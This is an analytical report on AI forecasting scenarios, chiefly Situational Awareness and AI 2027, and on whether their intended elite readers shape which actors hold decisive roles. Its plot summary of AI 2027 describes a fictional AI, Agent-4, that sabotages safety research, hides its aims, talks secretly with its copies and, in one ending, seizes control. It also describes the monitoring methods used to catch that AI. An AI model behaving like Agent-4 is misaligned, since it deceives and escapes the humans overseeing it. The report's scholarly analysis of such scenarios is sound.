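# AI scenarios written to persuade officials and executives, and how their audience shapes their cast

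## The question and how it can be tested

An AI scenario is a dated story, rather than a list of probabilities, about how events around advanced artificial intelligence could unfold. Forecasters, researchers and policy groups write such stories partly to work out what they expect and partly to persuade. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the best known, describes a committee of company leaders and government representatives that votes six to four on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. In one ending the committee carries on and an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while humanity fares better in the ending where the committee slows down. JD Vance, who as US vice president could contact the kinds of people on that committee, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

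Scenario writers may put elite decision-makers, the small group who run governments, their agencies and the leading AI companies, at the centre of their stories because those people are the intended readers. This hypothesis would explain why the characters resemble the audience. Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues warn in *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if their content is irrelevant to it. Writers therefore have a motive to write about the options open to officials, since little else is more relevant to those readers.

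Three other explanations lead to the same kind of story.

- Power over AI may really lie with a few people. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), their executives and researchers increasingly think that they cannot safely slow down alone, and urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.
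- The authors may come from that world and describe the rooms they know. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy.
- Stories may simply need protagonists. Scenario Plus' *Scenarios*, an introduction to the method for systems engineers, describes scenarios as almost always resting on a sequence of actions by intelligent agents, and ten people voting are easier to narrate than a shift in the labour market.

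Finding elite characters in scenarios written for elite readers is therefore only weak evidence that the audience shaped the cast. Evidence favours a hypothesis over a rival only to the extent that it is likelier under that hypothesis. If a few people really hold the power, writers will address them to change the outcome and depict them to be accurate, so the match would appear even if no author thought about flattering or engaging readers. The same is largely true when authors write both about and for their former colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding a match is 90 percent under the hypothesis and 80 percent under concentrated power. Someone who began at even odds between the two should then give the hypothesis a 53 percent chance after finding a match.

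The need for protagonists explains why individuals appear in a scenario, but not why they are presidents, since a judge, a union organiser or a hacker can carry a plot just as well. More than one explanation can also be true at once. An author may know powerful people, be right about their power and still give them a larger part because they will read the scenario. It is hard to find out how much the expected readership adds to the other two reasons.

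### What the terms mean

Even professional scenario writers do not agree on what "scenario" means. Goeminne and Mutombo recount in *The Field of Scenarios* that the early practitioners Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener used the word only for a course of events with its turning points, and called a description of the end state an "image of the future". Kahn and Wiener would not have called a prediction a scenario, so their usage would exclude *AI 2027*. Later writers have used the word more loosely. In this report, a scenario is any dated or step-by-step account of how events could unfold that its authors present as a story.

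The cast of a scenario is the people and institutions that act in it, not those who are only affected by events. Laid-off workers, for example, belong to the cast only if they do something, such as striking and shutting down a data centre.

The intended reader is the person the authors want to influence. Authors show who this is through what they say or how they distribute the work, and the two can conflict. A member of AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, told a commenter that the group's first priority was being correct, its second was explaining the ideas to a wide audience, and reaching specific powerful groups was "maybe third". The member added that the group does talk with people in government. This ranking is useful evidence, but authors have reasons to describe themselves as truth-seekers first and lobbyists second, and a list of who received briefings would be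 harder to slant.

A theory of change is a writer's account of how publishing a work will alter what happens. The effect can be direct, as when a minister reads a scenario and changes a policy, or indirect, as when voters read it and press a legislator, who then acts. *AI 2027* expresses hope for a broad conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it, which leaves open who will do the steering.

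A branch point is the event at which a scenario divides into different outcomes. A pivotal decision is a choice that, in the scenario, determines which outcome follows. The two often coincide, but a scenario can also branch on something nobody decides, such as whether a safety technique works.

Distinguishing a pivotal decision from mere influence takes care. In *AI 2027*, a leak to the press and a public backlash come before the committee's vote in both endings, so neither determines which ending follows. Yet when the committee votes to slow down, *AI 2027* lists public pressure among the committee's reasons. The public therefore influences the decision but does not make it. A lever is any means of changing the outcome, whether a law, a strike, a court case, an election or a company's choice. A scenario can leave a lever out, show someone pulling it to no effect, or make the whole outcome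 depend on it.

### How the choice of user shapes the cast

Some of the match between a scenario's readers and its cast follows from the type of scenario, regardless of any aim to persuade. *Scenario types and scenario techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios into three categories by the question the user wants answered, and divides each category into two types. Goeminne and Mutombo set out the scheme as follows.

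| Category | The user's question | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts follow the most likely development. What-if scenarios follow from a specified event. |
| Explorative | What can happen? | External scenarios vary what the user cannot control. Strategic scenarios vary what the user does. |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | Preserving scenarios adjust the present system. Transforming scenarios change a structure that stands in the way. |

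The simplest predictive scenario is its writers' best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as this kind of scenario, saying that their goal is predictive accuracy and that the work is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its two endings also fit the what-if type, in which the story splits at a specified event and neither path has to be the most likely. Each path is then close to a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what follows if a stated event happens, without an estimate of how likely that event is.

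Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids that don't fit a single category. van Notten (2003) separates forecasting, which runs forward from the present, from backcasting, which starts at a chosen future and works back. The race ending of *AI 2027* is forecasting in this sense, since it was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending. The other branch was added to depict a more hopeful ending. That does not make it a recommendation, but a wish about the outcome influenced the scenario at the point where the committee votes differently.

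The explorative category matters most for the hypothesis. In this scheme, external factors are those the scenario's user cannot control, and internal factors are the measures the user can take. An external scenario contains only external factors, so that a planner can check whether a strategy would survive under different conditions. A strategic scenario also includes internal factors and shows how the results of the user's choices vary with the surrounding conditions. *Managing uncertainty*, a review of scenarios for food systems, makes the same distinction between external scenarios, which cover forces outside the intended users' control, and strategic scenarios, which include policy.

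Nobody can classify a scenario as strategic without first naming its user. In a story where the United States stops selling advanced chips to China, the ban is an internal factor for the US government, which chose it, but an external one for a European minister or a chip buyer in Shenzhen, who can only adapt to it. If a European ministry commissions a strategic scenario, the scenario must include the ministry's measures, and some person or body in the story has to take them. The choice of user therefore adds at least one member to the cast, even without bias or flattery.

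The choice only partly determines the cast, however. Rival states, companies and voters can all appear as external factors, and the author decides how much they do. The definition also doesn't require the user's choice to settle the outcome. A strategic scenario for a ministry could show all of the ministry's options failing because a company elsewhere had already acted. The scenario type accounts for the user's decision appearing at all, but an author who makes that decision pivotal is making a further claim about the world, which needs an explanation.

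External scenarios omit their readers by design. When a company plans with them, as Shell did with scenarios for its own managers, the stories are about governments, markets and customers, and the managers do not act in them. So the hypothesis cannot hold for every scenario written for powerful people. At most it holds for those that include the readers' options or claim to predict.

Prescriptive scenarios show what would follow if someone took the course that the writers recommend. They belong in the normative category, although they tend to start from a policy, whereas Börjeson and colleagues start from a target. In these scenarios, the recommendation itself requires certain actors. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announces a scenario showing roughly how the group thinks the US government should act while AI capabilities rise quickly, and such a story can hardly leave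 the US government out. The report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for an international deal among the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and only governments can sign a deal of that sort. It remains unclear why the writers recommended action by governments rather than by courts, unions or shareholders.

Predictive scenarios are better for testing whether readership has an effect, because they are presented as their writers' best guesses, and a best guess should not depend on who will read it.

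### Five questions for every scenario

The same five questions can be put to an essay for security officials, a bank's note to investors or a film for the public:

1. Whom does the work address?
2. Who makes the decisions that change the outcome?
3. Who appears but only reacts?
4. Who is absent?
5. What does the work ask its reader to do?

Anyone who examines a scenario's cast before identifying its intended reader will be tempted to infer the reader from the cast, which would make the test circular. Evidence about the reader therefore has to come from outside the story, from prefaces, interviews, mailing lists and briefings.

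A commenter on AI Futures Project's site observed that every concrete scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide, who can override whom, and which actors will comply though nobody forces them. The assumption about compliance is easy to overlook. If a president in a story orders a halt and every company promptly obeys, the author has given the president a power that real presidents may lack, and has made the companies react rather than decide.

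Absence is the hardest of the five to interpret, because an author can have good grounds for leaving someone out. AI Futures Project discusses a law that would make AI developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese competitor is two months behind and a leading company is unsure whether it can trust its own system. The group thinks that such a law might earlier have stopped some risky public releases, but would not determine what happens from that point. It grants that the answer could differ if the main danger were criminal misuse, since those who enforce liability might then still be around long enough for the law to have an effect. The scenario thus leaves legislators and courts out of the decisive moment because of an argument about speed and rivalry. That argument is open to dispute, but it does not refer to the audience. An absence supports the hypothesis only where the authors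 give no such argument, or where they include the absent group when writing for a different audience.

Asking what the reader should do identifies works that are meant to bring about change by having readers influence someone else. A work for voters may show a president making decisions, with no voters in the cast, because its purpose is to get voters to put pressure on the president. This is a sensible approach, but it differs from the mechanism in the hypothesis, which concerns powerful people reading about themselves.

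### What would count for and against

The hypothesis gains most if the cast changes when the readers change. The best comparison keeps the authors the same. Suppose that one team writes a scenario for ministers in which ministers decide, and soon afterwards a scenario for trade unionists, about the same technology and the same years, in which strikes decide. The team's background has not changed between the two, nor presumably has its view of where power lies, and both stories need protagonists. Only the readership is left to explain the difference. If the hypothesis gave an 80 percent chance of such a change and concentrated power gave 20, even odds would move to 80 percent, against the 53 that a bare match could deliver. (These numbers are invented too, but the gap between the two results does not depend much on the exact figures.)

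Comparisons across different authors are weaker evidence. A group may write for European officials because it already believes that Europe matters, and that belief would then explain both its choice of readers and its cast. The comparison is stronger if the authors also state outside the scenario who they think holds power, because readers can then check whether the cast departs from those views. The scenarios must also be of the same type, since a shift from an external scenario for managers to a strategic one for ministers would change the cast by definition.

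Two findings would count against the hypothesis. The first is a scenario written for elite readers in which customers, employees, juries or voters make the pivotal decisions. This would be stronger evidence if the scenario is predictive or strategic than if it is external, because an external scenario leaves its reader out by design. The second is a scenario written for the public in which presidents and company heads make all the decisions. In that case, concentrated power or the authors' own background would explain the cast better than readership does.

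Some works that appear to be written for the public will in fact be aimed at officials, but a defender of the hypothesis should claim this only with supporting evidence, such as a record of private briefings or a launch event for legislators. Otherwise, every president in a popular story could be treated as evidence that the story was written for presidents.

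## Situational Awareness: an essay addressed to the people it calls decisive

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. He published the 165-page series of essays online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked on the company's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he calls the series his view of "the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade", which makes it a predictive scenario. It follows one course of events to superintelligence by 2030, with no branch point, but he leaves open how well the people in charge will cope.

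### From trendlines to a government project

The story starts by extrapolating past progress in AI, which Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add the equivalent of another half. Together they make a factor of ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. He also counts "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks on its own. He compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. A second jump of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, by about 2027.

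Aschenbrenner also predicted that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. A reading group published a review of the series when 13 percent of the decade had passed. *Retrospective Book Review* found the prediction "absolutely" true of homework and exams, but added that he had meant more than that.

AI that can do an AI researcher's job would then speed up AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading company. He doesn't expect progress to accelerate in proportion, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He assumes that a million times more research effort makes progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic improvement into one year. He credits his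 friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling objection, which is that tens of thousands of academics already do machine-learning research yet add little to progress at the leading companies. Extra researchers may therefore help less than his estimate suggests.

None of this would give the United States a lead if China could copy the results. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner separates a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, from the know-how behind it. He thought that thieves would gain little from the weights of 2024, but that the know-how needed protection at once because companies were already inventing the methods AGI would require. He forecast that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast because successful espionage usually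 stays secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national programme might work, describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", which is an estimate rather than a record of thefts.

Aschenbrenner brings the government into the story because, he argues, no private company can keep out a determined state. In *IV. The Project* he expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI helps a novice make a bioweapon or investigators find Chinese spies in the labs. The leading companies then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He compares this sudden turn to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP. He expects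 the government to be late and clumsy, as it was when it gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for early work on the atomic bomb.

### The part written for the reader

Aschenbrenner estimates that "perhaps a few hundred people" understand what is coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. In *Parting Thoughts* he says his scariest realisation is "that there is no crack team coming to handle this". He writes that children imagine heroic scientists and calm leaders will save the day, but the few people trying to keep things from falling apart "are you and your buddies and their buddies".

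These passages give the reader a part in stages. One person among a few hundred matters far more than one among millions of voters. If no better team exists, the reader can't leave the job to it. With "you", somebody who was reading about the decisive group becomes a member, and Aschenbrenner adds a deadline by saying that matters will rest with these people only for the next few years. He also supplies famous predecessors, comparing the group to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists of the atomic bomb. He signs off *The Project* with "See you in the desert, friends", as though the reader already had a place at the next Los Alamos. (Experiments on stories about the reader, a later subject, bear on whether such casting changes what people do.)

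One drawback of this casting is that if only those with situational awareness understand AI, a reader who doubts the forecast seems to prove that he lacks it. Aschenbrenner allows that the few hundred may turn out to be "an odd footnote in history", but he gives doubters no comparable role.

The essay's "you" fits AI researchers better than Pentagon generals, who would not obviously belong to a circle that Aschenbrenner describes as spending its weekends gossiping about the labs. Evidence from outside the text points to more powerful readers as well. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, likens the series to the "Long Telegram", the cable in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert America's elite to the Soviet threat. She reports that Aschenbrenner went on to hold private discussions with technology executives, investors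 and policymakers. He was apparently writing both for people who might work in the project and for people who might set it up.

### Who decides, and who is missing

Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable, so the decision to start it is not pivotal in this scenario. Officials can still choose when to begin, which allies to include and how to organise the work. The choices that might decide the outcome come later and fall to whoever runs the project. In his example, safety measurements on the next system look ambiguous while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody must then decide whether to delay the next training run by three months.

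Company heads mostly react. They build the technology that alarms Washington, then bring their firms into the national effort. Congress supplies the money, and in a footnote Aschenbrenner proposes that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but Congress never refuses or attaches a condition that alters events. Allied governments join a coalition. Britain is included because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries can share the benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. China, which steals, builds and races, is the only actor outside the United States with much initiative.

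Courts appear in a list of institutions that keep government power in check, although nobody in the story brings a case. Aschenbrenner defends the principle that democratic governments should control the most powerful weapons, yet no election changes the course of the project, and the publics of other countries do nothing. Five months before a presidential election, he wrote that the country would need the government "regardless of the Administration".

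He has reasons for some of these omissions. He argues that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but not when rules take years to write and the situation changes every week. In his scenario, lab employees lose their power to resist because AI will have taken over most of their jobs. Neither argument depends on who is reading. He gives no such argument for the passivity of voters and foreign publics, so those omissions support the hypothesis somewhat more.

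Aschenbrenner's background explains much of the rest. He claims to know, personally or through one acquaintance, everyone who could plausibly run the project, so flattery isn't needed to explain why AI researchers are in the story. But familiarity doesn't explain why he gives Washington the lead. The idea of a government project surprised his San Francisco friends, and he says he distrusted heavy government involvement in technology until he joined an AI lab. Either his argument about spies and chains of command led him to that choice, or his wish to reach officials did, and we can't tell which from one version of the story.

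### What followed publication

Few readers of the series are named in the record. Goldman reports that Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media and that policymakers and national security officials, whom she does not name, passed it around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. He later told Goldman that it had struck him as the document some general would read and conclude that "This requires action", but he named no general who had read it. The press also helped spread the series. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) drew ten takeaways from it within weeks and described Aschenbrenner as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

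According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner launched the hedge fund Situational Awareness LP at the same time as the essays. The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by that October. Its first backers included the investor Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner reportedly got to know Collison in 2021 and Friedman in 2023, so the essays can't have introduced him to either man. They did impress later investors, including Graham Duncan, who put his own money in, advises the fund, and found the series "provocative".

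The fund complicates the hypothesis because investors are the readers whose response is best documented, yet they make none of the decisive choices in *The Project*. Aschenbrenner gave them a larger role in a podcast tied to the fund's launch. He said that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI, and that an investor might make a hundred times his money if markets priced in AGI the next day. These few public remarks are too little to test how one author addresses different readers, because they don't amount to a second scenario. They are also compatible with *The Project*, where the government buys from private companies and investors could therefore grow rich.

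On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for something close to the project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They suggested multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a priority rating from the defence secretary that would move AI supplies to the front of the queue. Neither measure deals with the theft of secrets or the control of AI systems, two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project.

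The commission's call came five months after the essays and used the same analogy, but the available evidence doesn't establish that the essays prompted it. Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners interviewed by Axios (2025), said that he had raised the idea. He cited the risk that China would surprise the United States, named the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as models, and did not mention Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* places the essays and the call side by side and credits the essays with taking the idea into the mainstream, but also notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Kuiken could have come across it in the essays, in those older conversations or in a history of the atomic bomb. A connection is plausible, but documenting it would take a citation in the drafts or a commissioner's account of having read the series.

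### The same readers, different advice

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also wrote for national security readers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that a state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and that those rivals would sabotage the attempt, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and want governments to make the threat explicit enough that nobody tries. (The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has a related idea, mutually assured compute destruction.) The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced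 chips and model weights away from terrorists and to strengthen American industry.

The cast of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, is also mainly governments and their security agencies, while voters and courts have little to do. Aschenbrenner leaves the decisive choice to the people who run an American project, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves it as much to Beijing, which can wreck such a project or hold back. The two works share a readership and a type of actor but give opposite advice about what that actor should do. This is weak evidence about the effect of readership, since the works have different authors and *Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy proposal with no dated storyline.

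### Objections to the government project

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aschenbrenner's defence is that his main claim about the project is a prediction that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it. This defence is weaker when the prediction is addressed to people who can bring the event about, and he also argues that the government should start early.

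His stronger reply concerns the size of the lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that a lead of a year or two would let the United States pause to make its systems safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would force it to run enormous risks. This supports tighter security more clearly than it supports a race. He also writes there that the Chinese Communist Party probably hasn't fully grasped the importance of AGI, and is therefore not yet spying with full force. If he was right, a loudly announced American crash programme would probably have convinced the party that AGI was important. The commission's summary lists AI among the industries that China subsidises in pursuit of global dominance, but a state can want a dominant AI industry without racing to build AGI.

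Deterrence is difficult too, because the version Hendrycks and his co-authors propose requires each government to know how far its rivals have got, and satellites that can find a large data centre can't detect a better algorithm. Aschenbrenner expects that the project would have to guard its data centres against sabotage or outright attack, but listing that task doesn't show that anyone could do it.

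Other doubts concern the government's competence. *America's Superintelligence Project* favours securing frontier research but warns that setting up a national project and protecting it "wouldn't be easy". If the labs are already full of spies, merging them would bring the spies into the project. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, and his own examples of what foreign intelligence services can do include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He answers that only the state can vet staff intensively, jail leakers and defend buildings. He isn't confident that a government project would manage the dangers well, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups comes closer to "praying for the best".

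Aschenbrenner also argues that a company head with superintelligence might overthrow the government, whereas laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries. But those restraints depend on people whose cooperation the state needs. He says a company head could stage a coup without his employees because AI would be doing their work. He also expects the project to remake the armed forces around AI, and a president whose forces needed fewer soldiers would have fewer people able to refuse illegal orders.

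Events in 2025 did not closely follow the path to a government project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, observed that Washington was celebrating an AI Action Plan built on light regulation while Chinese intelligence services were very likely targeting American labs. Aschenbrenner can reply that he predicted this sluggishness, followed by a sudden turn around 2026 or 2027. That reply is fair, but it means that neither government action nor inaction before then could have counted against his forecast. The forecast can't be properly tested until the end of 2028, and by his own schedule the intelligence explosion may already have begun by then.

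## AI 2027: who decides in the story and who read it

Aschenbrenner left the hardest decisions to whoever would run his government project, and did not describe those people. Ten months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, in which a committee votes on such a decision in October 2027. The scenario also has a confirmed reader, Vice President JD Vance, so it allows a better comparison between characters and readers than Aschenbrenner's essays do.

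### The road to the vote

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each system helps build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year of such progress every week.

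Fear of China keeps OpenBrain from slowing down. In 2026, China's leader starts merging the country's AI research into a single effort, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2 the following February. China's DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power but is only two months behind by August.

Then an older system, Agent-3, finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when Agent-3 adds random noise to Agent-4's system, which suggests it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes that work a little like brain scans also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover more often than its tasks would explain. Neither result is proof, but the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is so close behind.

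Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, already nervous and worried that OpenBrain has become too powerful, expands its contract with the company and sets up the Oversight Committee. Company leaders and several government employees sit on it, but the story doesn't name them or specify how the ten votes divide between company and government. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would throw away America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

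In one ending, the committee votes to slow down. Engineers cut the private channel that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catch the copies contradicting one another, and shut the system off, and humans stay in control. In the other, the committee carries on and loses control of its AI, with the fatal result already described. Two committee members vote differently in the two endings, and AI 2027 does not identify them.

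### Who changes the outcome

AI 2027 marks only one branch point, the committee's vote. Several earlier choices determine what the committee votes on and how dangerous each option looks.

| Actor | Choices | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leaders | Put AI research first, keep the best systems inside the company, keep using Agent-4 after the warning | Create the danger and hide it from most people who might object |
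| China's leaders | Centralise research and steal Agent-2 | Keep DeepCent close enough that a pause looks reckless |
| The US president | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain in February 2027, sets up the committee in October | Leaves the company in charge for eight months, then gives officials a vote |
| Agent-4 | Conceals its aims and plans a successor loyal to itself | Makes carrying on fatal |
| Safety researchers and a whistleblower | Write the memo and leak it | Alarm the public and push the White House to act |
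| The Oversight Committee | Slows down or carries on | Settles which ending follows |

Most of these actors hold high office or run a company, but the whistleblower has neither an office nor a vote. The only successful collective action before the vote is a protest by OpenBrain's staff, which persuades the White House not to replace the company's chief executive.

*AI 2027* does little to flatter the people it puts in charge. The president leaves OpenBrain alone because technology executives advising him warn against killing the goose that lays the golden eggs. After the vote to slow down, the committee grows to between five and ten executives and as many officials, including the president. Some of these leaders fantasise about taking over the world, and *AI 2027* calls some of those in a position to try it sociopaths. Scott Alexander, the blogger who worked on the text, described the likely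 rule of such a group as "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Flattery is therefore a poor explanation for the cast, but the readership may still have shaped it, because a writer can also hold a powerful reader's attention by blaming him.

The slowdown ending also leaves open who rules afterwards. The committee controls the superintelligent systems, and AI 2027 says it could either give up that power or use it to end democracy. Congress might regain control if the committee splits and one faction chooses to go to legislators or the press, so even this route back to democracy starts with committee members. If the committee and the AI systems running the government and the army stay united, AI 2027 says Congress could do very little.

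### Who only reacts

In late 2026 ten thousand people march against AI in Washington, but the march doesn't affect any decision in the story. Programmers lose work, and the government placates the public with job training and unemployment insurance, then returns to the race with China. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals begin to favor regulation, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. Congress issues subpoenas after the leak, and in the slowdown ending it votes for a few payments to displaced workers.

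Allied governments have little say either. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean release outside the company, so the British government knows nothing about the systems it uses internally. After the leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the Americans continue their own deliberations.

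AI 2027 explains some of the public's passivity through secrecy and speed, without reference to its readership. Outside the company, only a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. People can't oppose a system they have never heard of, and by the time they hear of Agent-4, it is producing a year of progress every week.

It works less well for the British case, which depends on the wording of an agreement. If officials in London had insisted on a wider definition of deployment, at least one foreign government would have known about Agent-2 in early 2027. Voters also get a choice, in the 2028 election of the slowdown ending. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins. An opposition victory might have changed who controlled the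 AI, but AI 2027 mentions that possibility only as a campaign argument and has no branch for it.

### How the authors made it

Kokotajlo described how the scenario was written in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He began with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and others joined them over the following months. They wrote one period at a time, starting from the end of 2024. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play war games, in which people take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. They held about 25 games. They considered turning the events of one game into the scenario, but decided to write their own story and borrow ideas from the games.

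One idea that AI 2027 borrowed from its games was the lie detector. Players in one game used advanced AI to design a reliable one, which let the United States and China question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty. The president then tested his own staff for loyalty, and the game ended in a coup and a countercoup. In the published scenario, lie detection is one possible way to verify a treaty, but politicians don't want it because they would no longer be able to lie.

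The authors had a full draft in December 2024 and sent it out at the end of that month for their largest round of comments. More than 100 people responded. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the experts consulted included staff at Washington think tanks, congressional staffers and AI policy specialists, whom the team asked how American politics was likely to develop. The authors then spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website, while Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. Kokotajlo says the events themselves were the team's best guess. Alexander, who had volunteered part-time since October, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he could take no credit for the forecast.

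The plot existed before Alexander's main work on it, so it is unlikely that the audience shaped the cast through a professional writer who came in at the end and filled the story with presidents to please important people. But his colleagues were still revising the content in response to comments while he rewrote the prose, so people from the same circles as the likely readers had a chance to change the cast before publication.

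The people who commented on the draft could have inflated their own importance without vanity. A congressional staffer knows more about subpoenas than about strikes, and a draft corrected by such people will become more detailed about official Washington. But if the commenters had inflated their own importance, Congress would probably have a larger part. Congressional staffers read the draft, and in the finished story Congress issues subpoenas and does little else before the vote.

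Kokotajlo mentions one change to the cast, caused by the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. An early draft had the bill becoming law. AI 2027 has no meaningful regulation, so legislators lost a part. Similarly, he thought of the lagging companies' sudden interest in regulation while writing a private scenario at OpenAI, before he had a public audience to please. Both cases fit the view that AI 2027 describes power as its authors understood it from experience. They don't show whether the authors had officials in mind as readers from the start. Comparing the December draft with the published text would help, particularly if the committee appeared or grew after the comments from Washington.

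The need for protagonists only partly explains the cast of AI 2027, because ordinary people could have been characters too. At an earlier workshop held by AI Impacts, a small group that forecasts AI, some participants wrote about a day in the life of an ordinary person. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone talking to her AI husband. He wrote a dated timeline because he wanted to forecast. He regards day-in-the-life stories as closer to fiction, and he didn't think a forecast should follow ordinary people.

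The team also offered prizes for alternative scenarios. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo considered most of the entries weak. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. Kokotajlo marked it down as implausible, which seems fair, but the same kind of judgement about who can influence events determines which actors ever get a pivotal part.

### What the authors wanted, and from whom

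Kokotajlo and colleagues say that AI 2027 aims to predict accurately, recommend nothing and start a broad conversation. In the introduction to the PDF edition, they add that society is nowhere near prepared for superintelligence and that hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path to it. They particularly wanted people who disagreed with them to write their own scenarios.

The first two aims need some qualification. At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and admitted that the team had kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying. As for recommendations, the team rejects many of the choices in both endings but says that slowing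 down is better than racing, so a reader who takes the story to favor a committee vote to slow down has understood it correctly.

Kokotajlo also explained whom he wants to reach when he replied to online criticism of the scenario from Saffron Huang, who researches the societal effects of AI at Anthropic. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai, Huang says he assumes there are "no adults in the room" and therefore prefers a broad public conversation to persuading a handful of powerful people to use their influence. Aschenbrenner took nearly the opposite approach, inviting a few hundred insiders to see themselves as the people in charge.

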